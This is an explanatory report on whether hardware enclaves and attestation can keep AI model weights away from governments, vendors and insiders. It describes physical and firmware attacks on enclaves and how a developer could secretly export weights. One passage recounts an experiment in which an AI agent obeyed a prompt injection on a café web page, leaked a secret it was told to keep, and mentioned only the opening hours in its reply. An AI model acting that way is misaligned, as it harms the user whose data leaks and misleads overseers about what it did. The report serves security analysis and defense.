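An attestation depends on a secret that the manufacturer puts into the chip. In AMD's server processors, the secret is 32 bytes long and sits in fuses, tiny components that each store one bit and cannot be reset. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, explain how the chip turns this secret into a signing key. The firmware that runs the chip's security processor has a version number from 0 to 255, and the chip hashes the secret once for each step below 255:

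seed for version v = secret, hashed 255 − v times

Version 253 receives the secret hashed twice, and version 252 receives it hashed three times. Hashing is practically impossible to reverse, so someone who breaks into version 252 can't compute the seed for version 253. This should stop them from passing off old, flawed firmware as updated firmware. The real chip repeats the process for several layers of firmware.

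When a confidential virtual machine starts, the security processor puts the machine's measurement and the firmware version in a report, and signs the report with a key made from the seed. The verifier, the software that checks attestations, then has to establish that this key belongs to a real AMD chip. AMD supplies a certificate, a signed statement of whose key it is, and a chain of certificates links it to the AMD Root Key. No higher authority signs the root key, so the verifier has to trust it.

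NVIDIA's chain is similar. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) describes five certificates for an H100. One covers the key that signs the GPU's report, another covers the identity key fused into that particular GPU, and the other three lead up to NVIDIA's root. The verifier uses its own copy of the root certificate, so a tampered driver can't supply a false one. It checks with NVIDIA whether any certificate in the chain is no longer valid, then compares the report's 64 measurements with approved values, also supplied by NVIDIA.

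The vendor may be able to sign reports itself. In *TEE Anchor*, a paper on proving which organisation manages a machine, Sakurai (2026) writes that the vendor knows either the attestation key or the secret behind it. The vendor could then produce a false report for a real processor without touching the processor.

### The vendor as verifier

Developers can run a verifier themselves, but NVIDIA also runs one as a cloud service, the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). The service checks the GPU's evidence and returns a signed token, which other software can accept as proof that the GPU passed. NVIDIA recommends the service over the alternatives in the title of its guide, *Attestation using NRAS (Most Secure)*.

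When a server contains both an Intel processor and NVIDIA GPUs, Intel's verification service checks the processor's evidence, forwards the GPUs' evidence to NVIDIA, and includes NVIDIA's token in the token it issues. A customer who uses Intel's service for both checks therefore still relies on NVIDIA's verdict about the GPUs.

NVIDIA runs its verifier inside an enclave to protect the checks from tampering, so customers who want to check the verifier itself need another attestation. According to NVIDIA's privacy notice, the service also collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. With that information, NVIDIA could obey an order to approve a false report from one machine while treating every other customer normally.

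AWS's Nitro Enclaves are isolated virtual machines on servers built around AWS's own Nitro hardware. AWS's hypervisor signs the attestation, and the certificates lead to a root key that AWS holds, so ordering Intel or AMD to certify a false chip would not help forge a Nitro attestation. However, AWS also runs the machines and often the key service.

*New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes enclaves as separating the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. AWS does both for Nitro. A government could order that one company to sign a false attestation and, if AWS also ran the key service, to release the key.

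### What a root holder could do under orders

Someone who uses an AMD enclave no longer has to trust the cloud company's software or administrators, but does have to trust AMD. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) lists what the user is trusting AMD to do: keep backdoors out of the chip, protect the root keys, write firmware without exploitable flaws, and distribute authentic certificates.

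A government order, or a thief with the root key, could break that trust in several ways:

| What the vendor or thief does | What it achieves | Who could detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Certifies a false device | Software on any computer can sign attestations as a genuine chip | Someone who finds an unknown chip, or two certificates for the same chip and firmware version |
| Signs altered firmware | A genuine chip leaks keys or reports false measurements | Someone who can copy the server's firmware and compare it with the official release |
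| Has the verification service approve a bad report | A machine that should fail gets a valid token | Anyone who keeps the original report and checks it independently |

A false approval is the easiest to catch because the original report still shows what was wrong, but many customers may keep only the token rather than the report.

Altered firmware is harder to catch on AMD's chips. The signing key depends on the firmware's version number, not its contents. If AMD signed an altered version under an existing number, the chip would produce the usual key and the attestation would look normal. Shen and Qin discuss mixing a hash of the firmware into the key, which would expose the change and also prevent AMD from issuing several releases under one version number. NVIDIA's reports already include hashes of firmware, so an altered version should give a different measurement, unless the alteration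 also lets the firmware falsify the report. NVIDIA could add the new measurement to its approved list, but someone who had kept earlier copies of the list might notice.

A false device could be the hardest to spot. A developer can list the IDs of its own chips and reject all others, but the vendor could issue a second certificate using an ID from that list. A public log of every certificate, like those for website certificates, would make duplicates easier to find. The log wouldn't help if the vendor knew a real chip's secret and signed with the chip's own key.

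An order to a chip maker would be most useful against a developer that had made itself unable to hand over the key. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all have their headquarters in Santa Clara, California, so an American developer can't escape its own government's reach by switching between them. There is no well-known case of a government ordering any of the three to falsify an attestation, but such an order might well be secret, so this is weak evidence that it has never happened. The closest well-known precedent is from 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order for Apple to write and sign software that would make an iPhone's passcode easier to guess. Apple fought the order.

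### TEE.fail

A government with access to the machine may not need the vendor's help. *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, describes an attack in which researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix placed a device called an interposer between a server's memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at around $170,000, but they built theirs for under $1,000 from secondhand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

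The attacker also has to control the server's operating system, according to *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025), a report for the technology site Ars Technica. Whoever runs the server already has that control. One version of the equipment fits in a 17-inch briefcase, so an intruder could smuggle it into a data centre.

The attack exploits the processor's deterministic memory encryption. As long as the key stays the same, the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. If a stored value changes from 0 to 5 and back to 0, its ciphertext might go from 8C to 41 and back to 8C. An observer can't decrypt 8C, but can see that the first value has returned. Patterns like this can be enough to reveal a secret key.

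The researchers used them to recover the key that certifies an Intel processor's attestations. The processor came from a machine that Intel's system rated "UpToDate", so installing every available update would not have prevented the attack. With the key, they could sign an attestation for any software on any computer, even one without an Intel chip.

They then got past NVIDIA's attestation without breaking into a GPU. NVIDIA's report wasn't tied to a particular virtual machine, so the researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in another computer alongside their forged Intel attestation. Two applications, one of them an interface for a language model, passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no protection. If one of those applications had been a developer's model, the person running the computer could have read its weights.

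The researchers recovered signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors. These processors have a feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from seeing the encrypted memory but doesn't stop someone who taps the connection to the memory module.

### WireTap, Battering RAM and a software attack from 2026

TEE.fail followed two other physical attacks in 2025. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys* explains that the earlier two worked only with DDR4, an older type of memory, while TEE.fail works with the DDR5 memory in current servers.

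| Attack | Access needed | Hardware | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | Physical | Intel servers with DDR4 | Repeated ciphertext revealed secrets |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Physical | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 | Two addresses led to the same memory, which exposed protected data |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Physical | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 | Repeated ciphertext revealed keys |
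| BadFuse (2026) | Control of the server's software and firmware | AMD's EPYC Milan processors | Attackers recovered the secret in the chip's fuses |

After an earlier attack called BadRAM, AMD added a check at start-up for overlapping memory addresses. Asad and colleagues note that the attestation reports whether the chip completed this check. Battering RAM gets past the check by creating the overlap after start-up.

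BadFuse, Shen and Qin's own attack, needs no physical access. It extracts the 32-byte secret from EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of processors with the current enclave technology, by combining a flaw in how the chip loads firmware with missing write protection on its fuses. The hash chain protects the key for a new firmware version only if that secret stays hidden, so an attacker who has it can forge a report for any version, including one that AMD hasn't released.

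Shen and Qin told AMD about BadFuse in April 2026. AMD replied that an internal expert didn't believe any action was necessary, because the attack depended on a flaw AMD had already disclosed. That answer is weak because AMD's fix for the earlier flaw relied on the hash chain to distinguish updated machines from vulnerable ones, and BadFuse defeats the hash chain. New firmware also can't replace a secret stored in fuses. The firmware-loading flaw doesn't affect the newer Zen 4 and Zen 5 designs, so the safest response for a developer is to reject all attestations from Milan processors.

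Shen and Qin also list two other 2026 attacks on AMD enclaves, Fabricked and StackWarp. AMD has issued firmware or microcode updates for these, with new version numbers so that a verifier can reject machines that lack the updates.

### The vendors' answer

Intel and AMD say that physical attacks like TEE.fail are outside the scope of what their enclaves were meant to stop. Intel repeats this position in *TEE.fail* (2025), and AMD gives it as the reason for not planning any mitigation in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to GPUs.

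According to a technical paper from Intel (2026), Intel's memory encryption gives only partial confidentiality against physical attacks and no protection against replay, in which an attacker puts old data back into memory. The encryption works best if the attacker sees the ciphertext only once, as when someone steals a memory module. It is much weaker against someone who can watch the ciphertext change.

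The vendors accept this weakness for practical reasons. Intel's early enclaves for personal computers used stronger encryption but could protect only 512 MB of memory, according to Chuang and colleagues, while server enclaves had to protect up to 1 TB. Intel told Goodin that fuller protection would add significantly to the total cost of ownership. It also told the researchers that a microcode update couldn't change the encryption engine in existing processors. A proper fix will therefore require new hardware.

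Customers may not realise that physical attacks are excluded. Goodin found that NVIDIA claimed its technology protects against "anyone with physical access to the servers", and that Anthropic wrote that an enclave "includes protections against physical attacks". Schneier objects that physical access is exactly the threat enclaves are supposed to address.

### When the attacker owns the building

The vendors' position is fairly reasonable for an ordinary cloud customer, who mostly worries about hackers and dishonest employees. A large cloud company's guards and locked server rooms make it hard for either to install an interposer.

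A developer that wants to be unable to comply with an order must guard the enclave against its own technicians and the cloud company's, who are allowed to open the servers and replace memory modules as part of their job. An order could require these technicians to fit an interposer before a machine next loads the weights, or the state could take over the building and send its own people. Goodin writes that it is unclear whether governments could compel cloud companies to attack their own enclaves.

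Switching off a server to take it away erases the temporary keys in its memory. But its processor is still genuine and will pass attestation when someone turns the server back on. The key service may then give the server the key to the weights, unless the developer has removed that server from the list of approved machines.

Attestation also doesn't reveal where a machine is, as *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out. Several fixes proposed since TEE.fail try to supply that information. In Sakurai's design, an organisation signs a certificate for the ID of each processor it manages, and the verifier checks that the ID in an attestation matches one of these certificates. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements work similarly, and AMD lets registered cloud companies use signing keys that identify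 them.

These measures would stop an outsider from passing off a machine in a basement as one in a guarded data centre. Reports forged with an attestation key stolen from an unlisted processor would carry the wrong ID. But they assume that the organisation managing the listed machines is honest, and Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers who can physically reach those machines. A developer acting under orders could truthfully certify that a server belonged to it and then attach an interposer.

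Involving more than one company helps somewhat. *Mind the Gap* describes Data Center Execution Assurance, a protocol that requires evidence from both the chip maker and the data centre operator. An order to the chip maker alone would then be less likely to produce an attestation the verifier accepts, but a government with authority over both companies could order both. The Proof of Cloud Alliance goes further by having several independent organisations verify where a machine is and vote on adding it to a shared register. That makes it harder to lie about a machine's location, but the operator's technicians can still open the server after the inspectors leave.

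## Why does confidential computing protect a cloud customer but not a company under a legal order?

Confidential computing protects a cloud customer from the company that runs the machines. An AI developer that puts its weights in an enclave is the customer, so it still controls the enclave's software, the key policy and the choice of machines. A government can order the developer to use that control, and the developer can obey without breaking any of the protections. The enclave still stops the cloud provider from secretly handing over the weights.

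### Developer, customer and data centre

Suppose a hospital wants to run a developer's closed model on patient records, using a third company's servers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call these parties the data owner, the model owner and the service provider, and assume that none of them trusts the others. The hospital worries about its records, and the developer worries that someone will copy the weights. According to NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories*, the operator worries that a tenant's software might attack its servers.

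NVIDIA publishes a reference architecture, a blueprint for running closed models on machines the developer doesn't own. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out what each party controls and what it must not see. For the hospital, it works out roughly like this:

| Party | What it controls | What the design hides from it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Weights, enclave software, key-release policy | The hospital's questions, the model's answers, stored data and logs |
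| Hospital | Who uses the model, what goes in, where answers go, how long logs last | Plaintext weights and the keys to them |
| Data centre operator | Servers, firmware, network, storage | Plaintext weights, keys and the memory of the running enclave |

The operator can still switch off the servers or refuse to start the model, since enclaves don't protect against that.

Companies already sell systems of this kind. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI as using its Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on business customers' premises.

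Confidential computing is mainly designed to protect customers from whoever runs the computers. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains that such a company could otherwise read its customers' data, or run a different program than the one they requested and send back false results. With an enclave, it would have to collude with the chip maker to do either, so a customer who thinks that unlikely has good reason to feel safe.

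NVIDIA also lists threats that the design doesn't cover, including a compromised key-release administrator and a malicious guest image (the software that runs inside the enclave) supplied by the model provider. A developer worried about thieves can deal with both by guarding its own staff and systems. But a court order might require the developer itself to supply the malicious image, and the administrator would be one of its employees.

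### Code, policy and hardware

The developer normally writes the enclave's code, approves its measurement and sets the key-release policy. In NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow*, the model provider builds and signs the guest image, encrypts the model and defines the conditions for releasing the key. A separate key-release authority may keep the list of approved measurements and run the key service, but it carries out the developer's policy.

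Running its own key service protects the developer from a cloud company that might bypass the policy, but the developer then holds the key, and it is the company a government is most likely to order to use that key.

The developer therefore has three levers:

- **Code:** It can write a new enclave program and approve it.
- **Policy:** It can change who or what receives the key.
- **Hardware:** It can load the weights on machines that have no enclave.

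### The same order, served on two companies

Suppose a developer keeps its encrypted weights with a cloud company and runs the model in enclaves there. The developer runs the key service on its own premises. The approved program has measurement A, and the policy is:

release the key if the hardware is genuine and the measurement is A

If a government orders the cloud company to hand over a customer's weights, the company can copy the stored files and the virtual machine's memory, but both are encrypted. It can write its own program to export the weights, but the key service won't release the key to that program. It can start another copy of the approved program, which may well receive the key, but that program has no function for exporting weights. Unless the company attacks the hardware, it has nothing readable to hand over.

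AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* states that the company can answer legal requests for data only where it has the technical ability. The same applies to encrypted disks on Windows computers. Microsoft says it gets roughly 20 requests for recovery keys a year and can comply only if the user chose to store the key with the company. WFMD, an American radio station, reported that Microsoft gave investigators the recovery keys to several devices under a warrant.

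The government then serves the same order on the developer, which has at least three ways to obey.

It can approve a new program. An engineer adds a function that writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary file, and the altered program has measurement B. An administrator changes the policy:

release the key if the hardware is genuine and the measurement is A or B

The developer starts the new program in an enclave. The chips correctly report measurement B, the key service releases the key, and the program exports the weights. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) points out that running software in a confidential virtual machine doesn't restrict what it sends over the network or writes to disk. Attestation only identifies the program, so someone still has to check what it does.

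Editing the policy may be quicker, because an employee whom the policy permits to decrypt can open the stored file without an enclave. The policy could also allow enclaves in debug mode, which lets an operator inspect a running program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that if a debug-mode enclave can decrypt the weights, someone can probably decrypt them outside an enclave too.

The developer can also load the weights on ordinary servers. It may not need the key service if it still has a plaintext copy from training or a backup. Pattern Labs and Anthropic limit their design to inference and note that insecure backups could defeat it.

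To become unable to comply, a developer would have to give up or share control of the enclave program, the policy, and any leftover training copies, for example by dividing the key among several custodians. If it could never change the program, it could still edit the policy, and if the policy were locked too, it could still use a leftover training copy.

### Why it works better for users' data

Companies can use enclaves to lock themselves out of their users' data, even when they write the software and own the servers. Apple does this with Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from customers' devices on Apple's servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* rules out any special access that would let staff bypass the privacy protections, even to fix a serious outage. According to Apple's announcement, quoted in a forum post on ComputerBase, a user's device will send data only to servers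 that attest to running publicly listed software.

If Apple secretly approved a program that copied users' requests, their phones would refuse to send it anything, because each phone holds its user's request and checks the program before sending the request.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a similar system for businesses, Private Safety Processing, which looks for misuse without the company retaining customers' data. OpenAI says the storage is encrypted under the customer's control and that the company sees only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. An order to OpenAI for the stored conversations should then produce only ciphertext. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 government requests for user content in the first half of 2026.

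Only the developer has the model weights before it sets up the enclave, and its own key service controls which programs may decrypt them. A customer's phone can block questions from going to an unapproved program, but it can't stop the developer from giving that program the weights.

### Would anyone notice?

A developer could make secret compliance harder by publishing the enclave's source code and using a reproducible build, which produces the same program every time someone compiles the same code. Auditors could then build the program themselves and compare its measurement with the one in the attestation. If the developer approved a program that exported weights, the auditors would either see a measurement that didn't match theirs or find the export function in the published code.

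Parts of this already exist. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft Azure service with a public policy that lists the approved versions of the model and the software that runs it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that a well-designed enclave program can load many different models and might seldom need to change. An unexpected new version would therefore stand out.

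Princeton CITP's *Apple, FBI, and Software Transparency*, a 2016 post by Bryan Ford, goes further by proposing a scheme called witness cosigning. A device would accept an update only if both the manufacturer and a set number of independent witnesses had signed it. The witnesses might be companies, civil liberties groups or foreign governments. If Apple secretly made an altered version of iOS 11.2.1, it would have to show the software to the witnesses, who would notice two different programs with the same version number. Calling the altered one 11.2.1.1 wouldn't help much, because the witnesses would see a signed version that almost nobody had received.

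These measures can expose a change, but they don't necessarily prevent it. Ford acknowledges that witnesses might not recognise a well-hidden backdoor. Boing Boing's *Using distributed code-signatures to make it much harder to order secret backdoors* (2016) reports that he also conceded the scheme couldn't stop a government from forcing Apple to put a backdoor in every iPhone.

An experiment by Shiina and colleagues shows the difference. Their system, CORDE, writes a record of any user data before the data leaves the enclave. The researchers gave an AI agent a made-up secret, told it not to send the secret to anyone, and then asked it for a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed. Its reply mentioned only the opening hours. CORDE's log showed exactly what the agent had sent and where, but by then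 the secret had already gone.

Keeping such a log adds little delay. In a test with 723 tasks, CORDE made the average task 0.44% slower, and its records matched all 13,402 requests the agent sent to outside tools. A developer could keep a similar log of every program that receives its weights. But a single export is enough for the developer to lose control of them. People who find out that a government is reading their messages can stop sending them, whereas a developer that finds an export in its log can't take back the copy.

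The risk of detection can still deter an export. Shiina and colleagues assume that a company won't spy on its users if they could find out, because it would lose their trust. That assumption is reasonable for a company acting on its own, but one under a court order may face fines or prison for refusing, and may decide that losing customers is the smaller risk. Fear of exposure might instead deter the government, if it wanted to keep the operation secret.

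### When the order is secret

A secrecy order forbids the company to tell anyone about the demand. Ford calls the FBI's public order to Apple in 2016 a rare exception. He also shows how a government could defeat an ordinary public log by making Apple sign an altered update, making two American log operators sign false entries, and keeping the target phone offline so that it couldn't check those entries against anyone else's copy of the log.

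A developer under a secrecy order might not need to falsify anything. It could run the export program on machines that no customer uses, so no customer would ask for that program's attestation. The servers answering customers would still report measurement A. Publishing the approved measurements helps only if the key service actually uses the published list. Shiina and colleagues describe a related trick, the split view, in which a company records events in one log and shows users another. Both logs can run genuine software and pass attestation. CORDE prevents this by tying the service to a single log with its own key, which users can check before they send any data.

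The developer could also re-approve an old program with a known security flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that attackers may use a retired enclave of this kind to get at the weights, and a developer under a legal order could do the same. A public list of programs would gain no new entry, and if someone noticed the old version running, the developer could call it a mistake.

Auditors would make all this riskier, especially if they could inspect the key service and its records. But the government could try to bind them to secrecy too, or the developer could tell them that a new program was an urgent security fix. Ford proposes using hundreds or thousands of witnesses in different countries, so that no single government could easily silence them. That would protect the weights only if the key service couldn't release the key without the witnesses' signatures and the developer couldn't remove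 that requirement. The developer would then no longer have sole control of the policy, which protects the weights more than transparency alone.

### Forcing the order onto the developer

Without an enclave, a government that wants the weights can demand them from the cloud company without involving the developer. Virtru's *What Is a Blind Subpoena, and How Can You Protect Your Data?* uses the term "blind subpoena" for a demand that a cloud provider release a customer's data without telling the customer. The developer can't contest an order it doesn't know about, and the cloud company has less reason to contest it because the weights belong to someone else.

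If the weights are in an enclave and the developer runs the key service, the cloud company has only ciphertext, so the government has to approach the developer. The developer's lawyers can challenge the order in court, even if they can't discuss it publicly.

The encryption may also help the developer's legal case. *Compute Monitoring*, an article in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, argues that technical protections can support a reasonable expectation of privacy in cloud data, a test American courts use to decide whether the Constitution's limits on government searches apply. It also says the third-party doctrine may weaken this claim, because under that doctrine people can lose this protection for information they give to a company.

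The cloud provider benefits too. *Enclaves in the Clouds*, which examines the technology mainly under European data protection law, notes that after a leak the provider could use the enclave as evidence that the fault lies elsewhere. But the provider still has its legal duties, even for personal data it can't read.

Confidential computing probably helps a developer most when the order comes from a foreign government. Suppose an American developer runs its model in a data centre abroad. The local government can seize the servers or order the operator to hand over the stored files, but it still needs the key. If the developer has no staff or key service in that country, the government cannot order anyone there to release the key, and would have to attack the hardware or seek help from the United States. By contrast, the American government can serve its order at the developer's headquarters,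 where the people who control the code, the policy and the machines work.

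## How far have developers gone in keeping their own staff away from the weights?

Anthropic requires two people to authorise access to its model weights, and it limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold them. These controls make it hard for one employee to steal a model, but the two people could still authorise a copy for a government. To make itself unable to comply with a government's demand for the weights, a developer would have to hide them from all its staff. Pattern Labs and Anthropic have outlined how a developer might do this from the first day of training.

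### RAND's five security levels

Anthropic and others rate the protection of weights on a scale RAND published in 2024. Each level corresponds to the strongest attackers a system should be able to stop, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers | Some of what it adds for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Encrypted storage and a log of who had access |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Weights only on servers, and hardware security keys that staff must use to log in |
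| SL3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Restricted interfaces, and several approvals for every full copy |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Enclaves, and limits on output built into the hardware |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network or tamperproof devices, and keys that nobody can recover |

RAND first counts employees as a threat at level 3, where it offers three ways to let them work without being able to copy the weights. They can use software that the security team has judged hard to abuse, such as a service that accepts text and returns tokens. The team must judge carefully, because if a function returns any single weight by its position, someone can copy them all by calling it repeatedly. Staff can instead run any code on a machine that lets very little data out. Or they can work freely in a room where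 the computers have no outside connections and nobody may bring in or remove a storage device.

RAND suggests allowing at most 100 people to use the machines with limited output, 50 to use the isolated room and 20 to make full copies. Each copy would need approval from several people, including a senior executive. Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought weights could not be secure unless at most a few dozen people had access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

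Level 4 calls for an enclave that creates its own encryption key and never releases it. The enclave may run only signed code that auditors have checked, and that code may output only the model's answers. The enclave must also withstand physical attacks, and RAND noted that GPU enclaves did not do so in 2024. Any change to the code that handles the weights must be delayed, for example by 24 hours, so that colleagues have time to spot and block malicious changes.

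At level 5, the developer can keep the weights on a completely isolated network or put them in a new type of device. RAND bases the device on the hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that guards very valuable keys, such as those behind website certificates. The weights would exist only inside the device, which would run the model and allow limited fine-tuning. Both its circuits and its software would prevent it from outputting the weights. RAND writes that "no individual or group of individuals" could reach them in any other way.

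Such a device would come close to locking the developer out if no other copy survived. But RAND knew of no existing version and did not settle how a developer would copy the weights to more devices as demand grew. Level 5 also rules out recovering a lost key, so the developer could not regain access as an AWS customer can by asking AWS Support. RAND judged the level as a whole unachievable in 2024.

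### How long would it take to leak 1 TB?

Weights are much larger than most of what a developer needs to send out, so a slow enough connection can let answers through while making theft impractical. For level 4, RAND gives the example of a hardware limit on outgoing data of 5% of the weights' size per year. For a 1 TB model, that is 50 GB a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes per second, less than a quarter of the speed of a 1990s dial-up modem.

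| Connection or limit | Data out | Time for 1 TB | Time for 100 GB |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary 10-gigabit link | 1.25 GB a second | 13 minutes | 80 seconds |
| SL3 example, 1% a year | 10 GB a year | 100 years | 10 years |
| SL4 example, 5% a year | 50 GB a year | 20 years | 2 years |
| SL5 isolated network | 50 GB a month | 20 months | 2 months |

The last column matters because a thief may not need all the data. Compressing 8-bit weights to 4 bits halves the size, and part of a mixture-of-experts model might be dangerous on its own. RAND therefore advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the real size. The level 5 figure is less generous than it looks because it covers everything that leaves, including discs and paper documents. Several people must approve each item, and the level 4 limit on network connections still applies.

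Such limits are hard to combine with a busy public service. A limit of 1.6 kilobytes per second allows about 400 tokens per second across all customers, at roughly four bytes of text per token. In tests by Wang, Waqas and Smith, a single H100 running a small model produced more than three times as many. A developer could serve more people by running 1,000 separate copies, each behind its own limit, but a thief who took a different slice of the weights from each copy could then assemble the full 1 TB in about a week. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind, which some considered incredibly useful and others considered ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work.

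### A draft standard for level 5

Tight limits are easier to live with if a developer mainly uses its best models internally, which is the main case considered in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft from the SL5 Task Force. The non-profit, founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Contributors to the draft include OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head and a former head at Google DeepMind, though they don't necessarily endorse all of it.

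The draft puts the weights in "Weight Enclaves", which are isolated networks, each inside a single building, rather than isolated areas of a chip. Hardware limits how much data can leave. To stay within the limit, a developer could discard a model's intermediate reasoning and send out only its final answer. Staff may not write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and all software must be tested and signed before it goes in. Two people must authorise operations on the weights, and at least one must be a "custodian" with the highest of five internal clearances. Even custodians may enter the protected areas only in pairs.

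Thiergart and colleagues find current chips inadequate because Blackwell GPUs depend on the CPU's enclave to isolate their memory and check their code. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining permitted operations to extract data that no single operation would reveal.

A developer sometimes has to move a whole model, for instance to another data centre. If the transfer is too large for the bandwidth limit, the draft allows it on encrypted physical media. Authorised people can therefore still move the weights out on a drive, even though the limit blocks theft over the network.

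The draft treats the government mainly as an ally. It suggests that companies may need government help to vet their staff adequately, and it prefers government-certified encryption equipment where the state will cooperate. RAND also expected level 5 to require help from the national security community. Such help makes sense against foreign spies, but a developer that relied on its government to choose its custodians would find it hard to refuse that government's orders.

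### Anthropic's controls, in force and planned

Developers' practice has been weaker than these standards might suggest. In *Security*, a talk from May 2025, a co-leader of the SL5 Task Force said that AI companies sometimes still had weights on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

That month, Anthropic activated a set of protections called ASL-3 when it released Claude Opus 4. They include more than 100 security controls, among them the two-person rule for access to weights. The company also introduced "preliminary" limits on outgoing bandwidth, which help its systems detect and block unusually large transfers. It expected to lower the limits over time, until a thief would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

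These are the controls that Anthropic (2026) and its other public documents describe most clearly:

| Control | Status |
|---|---|
| Two people authorise access to weights | In force since May 2025 |
| Limits on outgoing bandwidth | In force since May 2025, in preliminary form |
| Temporary access only, with a written reason, a colleague's approval and a hardware security key | Listed as a plan in October 2024 |
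| Research tools that give no direct access to weights | Listed as a plan in October 2024 |
| Central records of all critical AI development, searched by AI for suspicious behaviour | Target of January 2027 |
| Major hardening of internal systems | Target of July 2027 |
| Inference in isolated environments | Planned for the "near future" as of October 2026 |

Many of the measures listed in October 2024 were already in place then, but Anthropic did not specify which.

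The two-person rule is part of Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which does not aim to stop every employee. On 14 May 2025, shortly before activating ASL-3, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state.

In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve on ASL-3. It also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers have security roughly at RAND's level 4 and restrict what insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", can do with the models. But these recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic writes that it cannot commit to following them alone.

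Anthropic is testing stricter isolation. In May 2026, it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October, it had built a prototype of its main workflows under extreme security, mostly to measure how much the security measures would slow people down, but it had not added physical security to match.

OpenAI said in a statement in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, from around 2023, that third parties use its most capable models through a programming interface so that the weights "remain controlled". That doesn't settle what its own staff can do. Companies have good reason to keep security details secret, and Anthropic redacts parts of its roadmap for that reason, so a company that hasn't described controls on its staff may still have them.

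Protecting the weights doesn't stop people from misusing the model. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at outside data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get an access key. They used Anthropic models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable. This was possible for several weeks in 2026, but nobody took any weights.

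### Hiding the weights from their owner

For models that need level 4 or 5, Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider two ways to prevent the owner from accessing the weights during training, or at least as soon as training ends.

One option is to train on ordinary but heavily guarded machines, encrypt the finished weights for use in an enclave, and immediately destroy the plaintext. This avoids the difficulty of training inside an enclave, but the weights remain readable throughout training, which can take months, and an order could arrive during that time. The developer would also have to destroy every other usable copy left over from training. Although an enclave can prove which program it is running, it can't prove that nobody kept a copy elsewhere.

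The other way is to do all the training inside an enclave and encrypt the weights before they leave it, so that no employee would ever have a plaintext copy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the design of such a system out of their paper's scope. It would have to go far beyond the single-server confidential training that Asad and Grunseid measured.

The key that decrypts the weights must stay hidden too. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe running the key service inside the enclave so that the key never exists outside it. They think RAND's top two security levels effectively require this. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the service would have to run continuously and hold the key in encrypted memory. If it shut down and no other enclave had the key, the developer would lose the model.

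Even then, the developer could regain access to the weights through a software update. If the key service accepts any new program the developer has signed, the developer can sign one that exports the weights. Refusing all new programs would prevent this, but the developer then couldn't fix security flaws in the old one.

A developer that kept all of its own staff away from the weights could truthfully tell a court that it had no way to hand them over, though it could still obey an order to run the model.

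### When both approvers have the same employer

The two-person rule works against thieves because two employees are unlikely to both be dishonest. Suppose one in a hundred people with access would steal the weights, and Ana needs Ben's approval to copy them. If their honesty is independent, the chance that both would steal them is 1 in 10,000. A court order removes that independence because their employer can instruct them both to cooperate.

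The other controls are no harder for the company to get around. Management can raise the bandwidth limit or use the approved route for large transfers, and 1 TB can be copied to a fast portable drive in under an hour. If a restricted interface can't export weights, two engineers can approve a new version that can, after a one-day review period.

These rules make it harder for a government to get access to the weights without the company's knowledge. An intelligence agency that recruited or threatened one engineer would still have to corrupt at least one more or approach the management.

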